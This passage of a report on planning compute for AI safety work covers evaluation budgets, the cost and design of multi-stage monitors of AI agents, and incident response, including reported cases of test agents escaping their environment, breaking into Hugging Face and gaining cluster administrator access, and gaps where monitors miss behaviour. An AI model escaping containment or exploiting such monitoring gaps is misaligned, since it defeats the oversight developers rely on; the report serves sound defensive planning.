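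That evidence does not justify cutting a reservation by 57 percent. The trials used public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, and when easy questions are repeated ten times, many of the repeats can be skipped. Early stopping also takes time, because a team has to see the first results before cancelling the rest. If it starts all 200,000 attempts at once to meet a three-day deadline, it can cancel few of them.

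A bigger worry is missing rare successes. AISI's *Early Stopping*, the manual for a related feature, suggests skipping the remaining repeats once a task has failed several times in a row. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of failing five attempts in a row and a 35 percent chance of failing ten. For a task such as breaking into a power station, a single success may be what the board most needs to know about. The AISI tool therefore prompts testers to collect more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. Testers can also run fewer repeats and more tasks, and *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) derives a condition under which sampling some tasks more than others gives narrower error bars than sampling all tasks equally.

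A small token budget is easiest to defend when the model completes the task within it. If the model breaks into the test network with 1 million tokens, the board knows it can do so and needs no more runs. Failure at 1 million tokens is much weaker evidence that the model can't break in, because it might succeed with more.

A small budget is also reasonable if more tokens no longer help. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit, divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, and call the remaining growth weak if the result is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Testers can calculate this from runs they already have, as long as the logs show when each success came. But the threshold is equivalent to a gain of only 0.3 percentage points between half the limit and the full limit, which is one or two successes in 500 attempts.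 With 12 tasks and 5 attempts each, a single success in the second half of the token budget is enough to exceed it.

The security company Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to hopeless attempts. The budget that minimizes this cost is a poor upper limit for a safety test, because a rich attacker may be willing to pay more. The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly, as Epoch AI points out, so an attack that only a government could afford when a model is released may be within a criminal's reach a year later.

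Testers sometimes keep a low token limit so that they can compare models over several years. AISI did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and said openly that the limit was low and that models could do more with a larger budget. A developer should be as clear with its release board. A result such as "the model solved 2 percent of the tasks" means little without the test conditions, so the report should give, for each test, the tokens and time allowed, the number of attempts, the checkpoint, the share of attempts that ran into a limit, and whether the score was still rising at that limit.

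### Signs that the testers had too few chips

The most direct sign that an evaluation had too little compute is that a large share of attempts hit the token or time limit while the agent was still making progress. The result is then a lower bound on what the model can do, and the board shouldn't read it as a failure.

Another sign is a small number of attempts, which leads to wide error bars. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. For three older models, the institute averaged results over 15 runs for budgets up to 10 million tokens, but over only 5 runs for budgets up to 100 million. It therefore has the fewest runs at the largest budgets, where the dangerous successes appear.

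Testers who are short of time may also report results from an earlier checkpoint. AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. A board that saw only the earlier checkpoint's results would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

Any of these problems can have a cause other than a compute shortage, such as a model that arrives late or too few staff. Outside testers may also face limits on access, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes. A record of how long each job waited for chips would help the developer tell these causes apart.

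### Human red-teamers

The same formula works for automated red-teaming if the developer counts the tokens of the attacking model and the grader as well as those of the target. Manual red-teaming needs very little capacity. Suppose the example developer (illustrative figures again) employs 50 testers who each send 30 messages an hour for eight hours, and each exchange uses 10,000 tokens. The testers would use 120 million tokens a day, which fewer than four GPUs could process during working hours.

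These testers need quick replies. A tester who sends thirty messages an hour has two minutes for each, including the time to read the answer and think of the next attack. If a busy queue adds two minutes to each reply, testers try half as many attacks in a day, and the company pays for the same working hours.

But four GPUs may not be enough to hold the model. A very large model can take up a whole rack, so the developer has to reserve at least one complete copy during the campaign, and a second if it can't tolerate an interruption. It should define the reservation by response time, such as a first word within two seconds for 95 percent of messages. Evaluation jobs can use the rack's spare capacity as long as the testers' messages go first.

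## Estimating the capacity that monitoring and incident response need

Unlike evaluations, which managers can schedule, monitoring runs for as long as the models do and grows with the traffic it checks. A developer can plan for it as a fixed amount of extra compute for every chip whose work it monitors. Incidents are rare and start without warning, but responding to one can take thousands of chips for several days. Incident response needs a separate estimate because it adds so little to a yearly average that a developer planning from that average would barely account for it.

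### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest public figure for monitoring overhead, "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The company published it on 18 August, a few weeks after agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

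That is much less than 20 percent of everything OpenAI runs. According to the headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to the problem, but the article corrects this. In August OpenAI required the new monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) that involved tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, it also required monitoring of all other inference with tools. Even in a reinforcement-learning run, the 20 percent applies only to the inference in which the model makes its attempts, not to the chips that adjust its weights. OpenAI did not publish how many chips do the monitored work, so outsiders can't calculate the monitors' share of its total compute.

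Suppose the example developer (all its figures are illustrative) runs its internal agents on 10,000 GPUs. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute the agents use, the monitors need another 2,000 GPUs, which is 48,000 GPU-hours a day at a cost of 120,000 dollars. Applying the 20 percent to all 100,000 of the developer's chips would reserve 20,000, ten times too many. If the agents and their monitors have to share the original 10,000 GPUs, the agents get only about 8,330, because each GPU of agent work requires another 0.2 GPUs for monitoring.

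Those 2,000 GPUs are 40 percent of the company's safety compute. If the company doubled its agents and kept its safety budget fixed, monitors would take 4,000 of the 5,000 GPUs and crowd out evaluations and research. The company can avoid this by tying the monitors to the agents' allocation, so that a team asking for ten more GPUs for its agents must also find two more for their monitors. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost rather than billing customers for it.

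The August estimate may already be out of date. By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The amount of monitored work has therefore grown, and the 20 percent may not hold for customer traffic. The figure is also a poor guide to how much compute misuse filters need, since they detect dangerous requests from people rather than bad behaviour by agents. A developer can measure that compute directly by running the same sample of traffic with and without the filter and comparing the GPU-hours.

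### How cheap filters reduce the bill

The simplest way to monitor agents is to have a strong model read everything they do, but this takes a lot of compute. OpenAI instead uses up to four stages that take progressively more compute, which it described on 29 October and which Diario TI's *OpenAI* summarises. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, which takes little extra compute because the model has already computed that activity in order to answer. If a classifier raises a flag, another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Suspicious cases then go to an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before anyone receives an alert.

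The overhead of such a system is the share of traffic that reaches each stage times the compute used per check at that stage, summed over all stages. In the example below, the filter flags 10 percent of the traffic, and the reviewer also reads a random 5 percent of the rest. One case in a hundred then goes to an investigator, which uses five times as much compute as the agent did.

| Stage (illustrative) | Share of traffic checked | Cost relative to the work checked | Overhead | GPUs for 10,000 GPUs of agents |
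|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100% | 1% | 1.00% | 100 |
| Reviewing model | 14.5% | 30% | 4.35% | 435 |
| Investigating agent | 0.145% | 500% | 0.73% | 73 |
| Total | | | 6.08% | 608 |

Without the filter, the reviewer would read everything, and the total would be about 3,070 GPUs. These compute figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and the example developer's planning figure is still 20 percent.

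The filter may miss something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5 percent of unflagged activity to the next stage. In the example, this sample takes 135 GPUs. It has only a one in twenty chance of catching any particular case that the filter missed, so it offers little protection against a single disaster. It works much better for a recurring fault. After 45 missed cases, there is a 90 percent chance that the reviewer has seen at least one.

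Some work may be too risky for a low-compute filter, or may trigger it too often. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends its frontier training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewing model. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. In the example, skipping the filter would raise the overhead from 6 to about 31 percent, so a developer should estimate the overhead separately for each workload.

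A weaker reviewing model might also save chips. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on Terra or Luna, two other models in the same series. Part of Sol's lead came from a prompt engineers had tuned for it, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates. It is therefore hard to tell how many more cases a weaker model would miss, and a developer should test one on recorded incidents before switching to it.

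Few cases reach the stages that need the most resources, according to Anthropic's figures for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the online monitor examined more than a billion decisions during the month. It blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint, or roughly 21,000 actions in the month and nearly 700 a day. The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, Business Today reports, so the 100,000 weekly flags mentioned earlier imply that it checks 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Only one flag in 2,000 reaches a human.

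Converting these counts into a number of GPUs requires knowing the length of the transcripts and the size of the monitoring models. The counts are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a monitor that missed most bad behaviour would have a low blocking rate too.

### Allowing for busy hours

If a monitor has to approve each action before it happens, it needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Suppose the example developer's agents use 10,000 GPUs on average but 14,000 on a weekday afternoon, and half of the monitoring overhead goes to online checks. The online monitors then need 1,400 GPUs at the peak. The offline monitors can catch up at night and need only 1,000, for a total of 2,400. If all the monitors ran online, the total would be 2,800.

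The acceptable backlog for offline monitors depends on how quickly someone has to act on their findings. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing something concerning. If the responsible teams can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Such deadlines are pointless if the monitor is already six hours behind.

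Staffing can matter more than compute for incident response. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, because false alarms would otherwise be too frequent. Alerts about other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. Faster monitors would not speed up the response to a problem that starts in internal Codex traffic overnight.

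### What responders need chips for

The agents in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 used a research model that OpenAI ran only internally. After leaving their isolated test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Diario TI, OpenAI did not have its monitors for misaligned behaviour switched on during those tests.

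The breach led Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own tests. The search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. On 30 July Anthropic reported the three incidents mentioned earlier, the first of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August its staff found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally run automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

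Containment is the first step in responding to an incident, and it usually frees chips. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. Responders can't trust the idle chips for their investigation, because an intruder may still control those machines. A developer should therefore keep at least part of its incident reserve outside the clusters where its agents run.

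Preserving logs takes storage and hardly any GPU time, but missing logs can greatly increase the GPU time needed for the search. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so reviewers could find dangerous exchanges only by searching the raw transcripts. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, rereading them all at the example developer's speed of 4.32 million tokens per GPU-hour would take about 62,000 GPU-hours.

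The search can be the largest job. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, it used an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

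Anthropic did not publish the compute this took. The table below assumes 20,000 tokens per transcript and the example developer's speed.

| Transcripts that a model reads (illustrative cost) | GPU-hours | Time on 500 GPUs | Time on 2,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 650 | 1.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 9.2 million | 42,600 | 3.5 days | 21 hours |
| 481 million | 2,230,000 | 186 days | 46 days |

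A first pass that uses little compute shortens the search from six weeks to a day. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower. The runs behind the incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so their transcripts may be far longer than 20,000 tokens. But a model reads text much faster than it writes it, and a reviewer mostly reads. It is also unclear whether more chips would have prevented the first miss, since Anthropic cites the number of transcripts and its wish for speed, not a lack of compute.

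Reproducing the behaviour requires the exact version of the model. The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so an investigator needs those old weights, working software to run them and machines that can hold them. Extra chips do little to shorten a 34-hour run, but investigators don't always have to start at the beginning. Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently.

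Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A few dozen attempts per model are enough to detect a difference that large, but showing that a fix has made the behaviour rare takes many more. Even 300 attempts without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 100 million tokens per attempt, those 300 attempts would take the example developer about 6,900 GPU-hours. Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation carry over to the real world.

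Retesting a monitor takes much less compute, because the monitor only has to read the recorded transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face's systems. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and its engineers already knew what had happened. A real case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection that early also leaves responders with far fewer transcripts to search than they would have after three or seven months of undetected activity.

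In Anthropic's retests, new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, but a new offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. Running the same monitor with more compute would not necessarily have helped. Responders should have a second model available, preferably from a different series, to read logs that the first may misjudge. They should also check in advance that the second model's safeguards allow it to analyse malicious code, since a model that refuses such requests is of little use after a break-in.

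If customers use the faulty model, moving them to another one creates a separate demand for capacity. OpenAI had no customers to move in July because its research model was internal. Suppose the example developer has to replace a model that runs on 15,000 GPUs with an older one that needs 20 percent more chips for the same traffic. It would need 3,000 extra GPUs, more than the 2,000 it has reserved for safety work. The customer business should plan for this itself, perhaps by accepting slower replies or tighter rate limits until the repaired model returns. Engineers should keep at least one copy of the fallback model running so that they know it works.

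### The example developer's surge

The example developer assumes that incidents are active in 4 percent of all hours, or about 350 hours a year. Responders need more than 500 GPUs in half of those hours and more than 3,000 in 5 percent of them. For scale, the search through 9.2 million transcripts would take 3.5 days on 500 GPUs or 14 hours on 3,000. These numbers are illustrative and leave out customers' fallback capacity. Two companies' experience in one summer is too little data to estimate the actual need.

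The developer has to assume a distribution for demand to fill in the values between 500 and 3,000. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve, suits a quantity that is usually modest and occasionally very large. The median is 500, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(3,000 ÷ 500) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.09. The divisor is 1.645 because 5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

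| GPUs available to responders (illustrative) | Share of incident hours in which they need more | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 175 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 92 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 18 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 6 |

If responders could use all 2,000 reserved GPUs, they would run short for about 36 hours a year. Those hours would probably be spread unevenly, and could all fall in the first two days of a single bad incident.

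Demand during incident hours averages about 905 GPUs, or roughly 317,000 GPU-hours a year, which costs 0.8 million dollars. That is less than 1 percent of the company's safety compute and is equivalent to only 36 GPUs running all year. Whether a standing reserve is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on the cost of holding chips during the 96 percent of hours without an incident.

The estimate depends most on the largest incidents, which the developer knows least about. If demand exceeded 6,000 GPUs in 5 percent of incident hours, with the same median, the 2,000 GPUs would be too few for about 63 hours a year. Past incidents are of little use for estimating demand this high, so the developer could run a drill with an old set of transcripts and record how many GPU-hours the search, the reproduction and the retest each take.

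Compute assigned to monitoring can't serve as a reserve for these surges, because an incident tends to increase the need for monitoring. Both OpenAI and Anthropic extended their monitoring in the weeks after July. If the example developer responded to an incident by monitoring another 5,000 GPUs of work, it would need 1,000 more GPUs for monitors while its investigators were still searching the logs.

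## Ways to hold the capacity: dedicated machines, quotas and preemption

A developer can hold capacity for safety work in five main ways. It can set machines aside, give the safety team a quota that other teams can borrow, let urgent jobs interrupt ordinary ones, guarantee the safety team a token rate on the system that serves customers, or sign a contract for chips elsewhere. Supercomputer centres have experience with the first three from urgent computing, which means running jobs whose results are useless if late, such as tornado forecasts. Those centres mostly run simulations, so their rules apply to AI developers better than their timings do.

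The entries below are rough judgements about a developer that has prepared well.

| Arrangement | Time until usable | Idle cost | Isolation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | Seconds to minutes | Every unused hour | Strong | Too small for the worst day |
| Quota that others may borrow | About 30 minutes, plus loading the model | Only the part the owner keeps back | Moderate; borrowers use the same machines | Borrowers leave late |
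| Priority class with preemption | Minutes to an hour | Almost none, but each use destroys some work | Moderate | Too many jobs hold the top rank |
| Guaranteed tokens on the serving system | Seconds | Almost none | Weak | The system runs the wrong version of the model |
| Outside surge contract | Hours, or weeks without rehearsal | A standby fee | Strong against an intruder, but the weights leave the building | The supplier is short of chips too |

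### Dedicated machines

The simplest arrangement is a cluster that only the safety team can use. Engineers install the monitors and evaluation software and load the models. The cluster can have its own network and administrators, so an intruder in the research clusters doesn't automatically get access to it.

Dedicated machines can sit idle. *The Technologies Required for Fusing HPC and Real-Time Data* (2020) rejects keeping a supercomputer just for disasters because it would be idle most of the time. Weather services can justify their own machines because they run forecasts continually. An AI developer's monitoring is also continual, while incidents, like disasters, are occasional. The example developer (all its figures are illustrative) should therefore give its monitors 2,000 GPUs of their own. Another 2,000 reserved only for incidents would be busy less than 2 percent of the time.

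Splitting up machines also wastes the capacity that services reserve for rare peaks, because low-priority jobs can no longer use it between peaks. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the software that assigns Google's jobs to machines. It reports a simulation of separating important services from other work in 15 groups of machines. For this reason, the median group would have needed 20 to 30 percent more machines. The simulation predates the current generation of AI chips, so the percentage may be quite different now, but the reason still applies.

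Infrastructure managers may resist leaving chips idle because their bosses judge them on utilisation. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that supercomputer centres commonly keep over 95 percent of their capacity in use. Some have lowered their utilisation target or excluded certain machines from the calculation. An AI developer could likewise exclude its incident reserve.

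### A quota that others may borrow

Runway, which trains video-generation models, lends out its idle reservations. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, explain how its engineers do this with Kueue, a free program that decides when a job may start. In their example, one team owns 80 GPUs and uses 64, another uses 24 of its 40, and a third uses none of its 32. A shared queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs for jobs that tolerate interruption. When an owner submits a job that needs its GPUs back, Kueue stops borrowers' jobs, starting with the lowest priority, and admits the owner's job once enough quota is free. Runway's utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points.

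The owner may have to wait 20 to 30 minutes for its own job to start after the borrowers are told to stop. Programs take time to shut down, and one preemption can lead to others. The example developer has promised its incident team 2,000 GPUs within 30 minutes, so this delay could use up all of that time before anyone has loaded a model.

A lending limit removes part of the wait. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* defines it as the most quota an owner lets others borrow. If the safety team lends 1,500 of its 2,000 GPUs and keeps 500 idle, responders can start on those 500 immediately, and they need no more than that in half of all incident hours.

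A quota doesn't help when a team needs more GPUs than it covers. Under the standard rules in Kueue's *Preemption*, a team can take GPUs from another team only if the other team is using more than its quota. Responders who have filled their quota of 2,000 GPUs and need 3,000 therefore can't take GPUs from a research team that is within its own quota without a different rule.

### A priority class that preempts other jobs

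A priority class lets a job displace lower-priority ones, whichever team owns the chips. Google's Borg sorts jobs into four bands, from highest priority to lowest: monitoring, production, batch and best effort. ("Monitoring" here means monitoring Google's own services, not AI models.) If a high-priority task doesn't fit, Borg kills lower-priority ones, starting with the lowest, and puts them back in the queue.

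Google sells production-level quota only up to the capacity that exists, according to Verma and colleagues, so a team that has bought it can expect its job to run. Google oversells only lower-priority quota. A developer should copy this limit. Google also forbids production tasks from preempting each other, since each displaced task could otherwise displace another. A developer with the same ban would have to put incident jobs in a higher priority band than evaluations so that incident jobs could displace them.

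Maheshwari, Borch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating HPC Scheduling Strategies for Urgent Workloads*, measured the effect of preemption on a 22-machine test cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They submitted artificial jobs, 5 to 10 percent of them urgent. Urgent jobs waited 1.5 minutes on average with preemption and 4.5 minutes with top priority alone, while ordinary jobs waited over three hours in both cases. Priority alone did well because no job could run for more than 15 minutes, so machines became free often. Priority alone would do far worse on a cluster full of three-day training jobs. For the same reason, an AI developer shouldn't follow their advice to use priority without preemption for urgent jobs that run for over an hour.

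Computing centres have to agree on the rules before an emergency. *SPRUCE*, by Beckman, Nadella and colleagues, describes an early system for urgent jobs on American research supercomputers. Each centre could choose to run the urgent job next, suspend the jobs already running, make them save their work and stop, or kill them. When the paper was written, the system used only the mildest option, running the urgent job next, which can mean waiting hours or days.

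### Guaranteed tokens on the serving system

The system that serves customers already runs many copies of a model. A developer can label the safety team's requests and guarantee them a rate in tokens per second. The router, a program that distributes requests among the copies, then sends labelled requests first and delays or refuses others when the system is full. At the example developer's speed of 4.32 million tokens per GPU-hour, the capacity of 1,000 GPUs is 1.2 million tokens per second. Customers can use any capacity the safety team doesn't use.

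This approach suits log searches, grading test answers and offline monitoring, as long as a production model can do the reading. It doesn't work for evaluating an unreleased model or a model without its safeguards, because the serving system doesn't run those versions. It also fails if the production model caused the incident.

Long requests slow the system down, so the guarantee should also state the length of requests it covers, and engineers should test the guaranteed rate with real transcripts of agents' work.

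### Outside surge capacity

A surge contract gives the developer the right to use chips in another company's data centre. Suppose the example developer can get 1,000 GPUs within four hours of asking. Its engineers install their software there beforehand, test the models on those chips and arrange a secure way to move the weights. When the duty officer calls, the supplier takes its lower-priority customers off the machines. The responders then copy over the logs and start work.

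*Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) similarly recommends spreading urgent disaster work over several supercomputers. If one machine fails, the work can move to another, and no single centre has to give up all its capacity. An AI developer can also keep using a separate site if an intruder controls the main clusters, though copying the weights there creates a new risk of theft.

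Preparation takes most of the effort. Beckman and colleagues point out that an emergency leaves no time to move software to an unfamiliar machine, so teams must test it there in advance. A supplier may also have sold the same spare chips to several developers, expecting that they won't all need them at once. They would if one flaw affected the whole industry, so the contract should state whether other customers have a claim on the same machines.

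### What preemption costs

The *Preemption* page of the manual for Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputer centres use, describes three main ways to displace a job: cancel it, put it back in the queue, or suspend it and resume it later. Supercomputers at two Japanese universities could suspend their normal jobs within 30 seconds to forecast a tsunami. But a suspended job stays in memory, so a large AI model may leave no room for another model.

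Training jobs usually have to stop and restart when preempted. A job that saves its progress at regular intervals loses only the work since the last save, as Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions* explains. If the example developer stops training on 2,000 GPUs and the jobs save every hour, it loses about half an hour of work on average, or 1,000 GPU-hours. If the jobs save every four hours, it loses about 4,000 GPU-hours.

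Advance notice reduces the work lost to preemption, but Slurm gives none by default. A few minutes may be enough for a small job to save its work, while a very large one can take much longer. Google's Borg delivers notice only about 80 percent of the time, so jobs still need to save regularly.

Machines that serve customers have to drain before they can be reassigned, finishing the requests in progress and declining new ones. A chat reply may take under a minute, while an agent can work for hours, but the router can move the agent to another machine between steps if the system has stored its transcript. Engineers should set a time limit on draining, because a single long reply could otherwise hold up a whole rack.

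The responders' model then has to be loaded. Suppose they need 20 copies of a model with a trillion weights of one byte each. That is 20 terabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to load from shared storage that delivers 20 gigabytes a second. If this is added to Runway's 20 to 30 minutes, the responders wait 37 to 47 minutes and the example developer breaks its promise. Storing the weights on the machines' own disks beforehand would avoid most of the loading delay. Machines can also pass copies to one another, as Borg's do with program files.

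Teams accept interruption more readily if they get something in return. Beckman and colleagues suggest refunding lost hours, putting displaced jobs near the front of the queue, and charging a lower hourly rate when teams agree to interruption in advance. NC State HPC instead counts interrupted attempts as usage, which gives users a reason to save their progress often. A developer that wants researchers to volunteer their jobs for interruption should probably offer the refund, at least for jobs that saved regularly.

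### When the peaks coincide

The example developer needs 965 GPUs for a three-day evaluation, 2,000 for monitoring and 3,000 for a large incident. Running all three at once would take 5,965 GPUs, more than the 5,000 it has for all safety work, even without any safety research. Monitoring and the incident alone would take all 5,000. The total could be higher, since monitoring needs 2,400 GPUs on a busy afternoon and responders need more than 3,000 in 5 percent of incident hours.

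Holding 5,965 GPUs all year would be wasteful if the peaks rarely coincide. Suppose the monitors have their own 2,000 GPUs, research has 1,000, and evaluations share the remaining 2,000 with incident response. The company runs four of these evaluations a year, for a total of 288 hours. If an incident starts during one, the evaluation keeps its 965 GPUs and the responders have the other 1,035.

| Timing of evaluations and incidents (illustrative) | Hours a year when both are active | Hours a year when responders run short |
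|---|---|---|
| Evaluations have separate chips | Doesn't matter | 36 |
| Shared reserve, unrelated timing | 12 | 37 |
| Shared reserve, every evaluation falls during an incident | 288 | 79 |

Sharing is clearly better if the timing is unrelated. It adds less than two hours of shortage a year. Avoiding that shortage would take another 965 GPUs all year, or about 8.5 million GPU-hours, of which the evaluations would use only about 280,000.

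But the timing may well be related. A powerful new model is most likely to do something unexpected while testers are trying to bring out its dangerous abilities, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. Such an incident can also raise the other peaks. The 1,000 extra GPUs for wider monitoring would bring the total to 6,965. Stopping the test would free 965 GPUs, but responders couldn't trust those machines straight away, and the evaluation would have to run again before the release.

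Supercomputer centres have the same difficulty. In the Oak Ridge experiments, a burst of urgent jobs filled the cluster for the first two and a half hours of one run. The average urgent job waited 49 minutes, even with preemption. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says that combining reservations with preemptible jobs works well at fairly small scales, but is less certain to work for jobs that need a large part of the machine. It also has no solution yet for a nearby supernova, when several physics experiments would need urgent analysis at once with no reservation in place.

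The developer therefore needs to rank its safety work. Monitors that check live actions should come first, unless the developer stops the work they check. Incident response comes next, then release evaluations, then research. Evaluations can rank below incident response only if the release waits for them. If managers insist on the launch date, the developer needs to find the missing 965 GPUs elsewhere.

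### What to shed first, and who decides

Those GPUs have to come from other parts of the company, so managers should agree before an emergency on the order in which to take them. The ladder below is a proposed order for the example developer. Each step lists all the capacity that would be freed by stopping that work completely, though the duty officer would normally take only part of it.

| Step | What gives way | GPUs (illustrative) | Who may order it at three in the morning |
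|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch jobs, such as research experiments | 10,000 | The duty officer alone |
| 2 | Internal agents | 10,000 | The duty officer alone |
| 3 | Free users | 9,000 | The duty officer, after alerting the engineer on call for customers |
| 4 | Paid users with no guarantee | 24,000 | The executive on call |
| 5 | Contracted users | 12,000 | The chief executive or a named deputy, with a lawyer on the phone |

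Batch jobs are paused first because they can resume later and nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Internal agents are paused next, which also frees the GPUs used to monitor them. The order should exempt agents that are helping with the investigation, or the responders could switch off their own log search.

The developer can tighten customers' rate limits gradually. It could halve the free allowance before closing free access, then slow replies to paid users before refusing any of their requests. Contracted users come last because the company has promised them a level of service and may face penalties for breaking that promise. Some may also be hospitals or emergency services that depend on the model. The developer should list the customers to protect before an incident, since nobody can compile the list reliably during one at night.

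The other 30,000 research GPUs run large training jobs, which the ladder leaves out. A large training run typically needs all its machines at once, so taking 1,000 of its chips would probably halt the whole run until engineers restarted it. The duty officer should be able to stop a run at once if the run itself is dangerous, but the decision can go to the executive on call if the company only needs the chips.

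In most cases the first step would be enough. Even with the extra monitors, the example developer needs only 1,965 more GPUs, plus whatever research requires, and batch jobs hold 10,000. The later steps matter if an intruder makes whole clusters unusable, or if the developer has to replace a faulty model with one that needs 3,000 more GPUs.

At Idaho National Laboratory, users request higher priority through a support ticket, and a director can authorise it for a short, fixed period. That works for a foreseeable deadline, but not for a break-in on a Sunday night. The SPRUCE system instead gave selected scientists authorisation codes in advance. The idea came from the cards that let American hospital managers and fire chiefs make priority phone calls when the network is jammed. Holders could pass a code to a colleague, and the priority it gave typically lasted between 4 and 24 hours. The system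 logged every request, and holders who misused a code could lose it.

An AI developer could issue similar codes to its duty officers. A code might cover the first three steps for 12 hours, after which someone more senior would have to renew it. For step 4, if neither the executive on call nor a deputy answers within 15 minutes, the duty officer should be able to proceed and explain the decision in the morning. Step 5 could reasonably wait until someone senior answers, because the first four steps free more than half of the company's chips.

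All SPRUCE authorisations went through one website, so if the website failed, no urgent job could get priority. An AI developer that runs its approval system inside a research cluster could lose that system to the same intruder it is trying to stop. The duty officer needs a second way to authorise urgent jobs, such as phoning an engineer who can free the chips by hand.

### Signs that a reserve will fail

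A developer that lends out its reserved chips may go months without learning whether it can get them back quickly. One warning sign is that borrowers never have to return any. Researchers who have used the same 1,500 GPUs since spring will start to plan deadlines around them, and their managers will ask for exemptions. The developer can test the reserve by reclaiming some chips at random every week and recording how long it takes. It should also check for settings that protect running jobs. Slurm, for example, lets administrators set a minimum time a job must run before others can displace it. If that minimum is six hours, chips whose current jobs started recently can't count towards the promised 2,000 GPUs in 30 minutes.

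Preemption may be off, as it is by default in Slurm. Turning it on requires restarting the scheduler, which is a bad thing to attempt for the first time during an attack.

The reserved quota may also exceed the number of working chips. Kafonek and Dorsey describe jobs that Kueue admitted because quota was free but that then had to wait for a machine. Runway now uses an automatic check to block any change that would make its reservations exceed its real capacity. That check would not detect a machine that somebody is using outside the quota system.

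Reserved capacity also doesn't help if the chips are the wrong type. Kueue checks quota separately for each type of hardware (a "flavor" in Kueue), so engineers can reserve the type that the incident team's software runs on. A list of the chips each type of job has run on would show any gaps.

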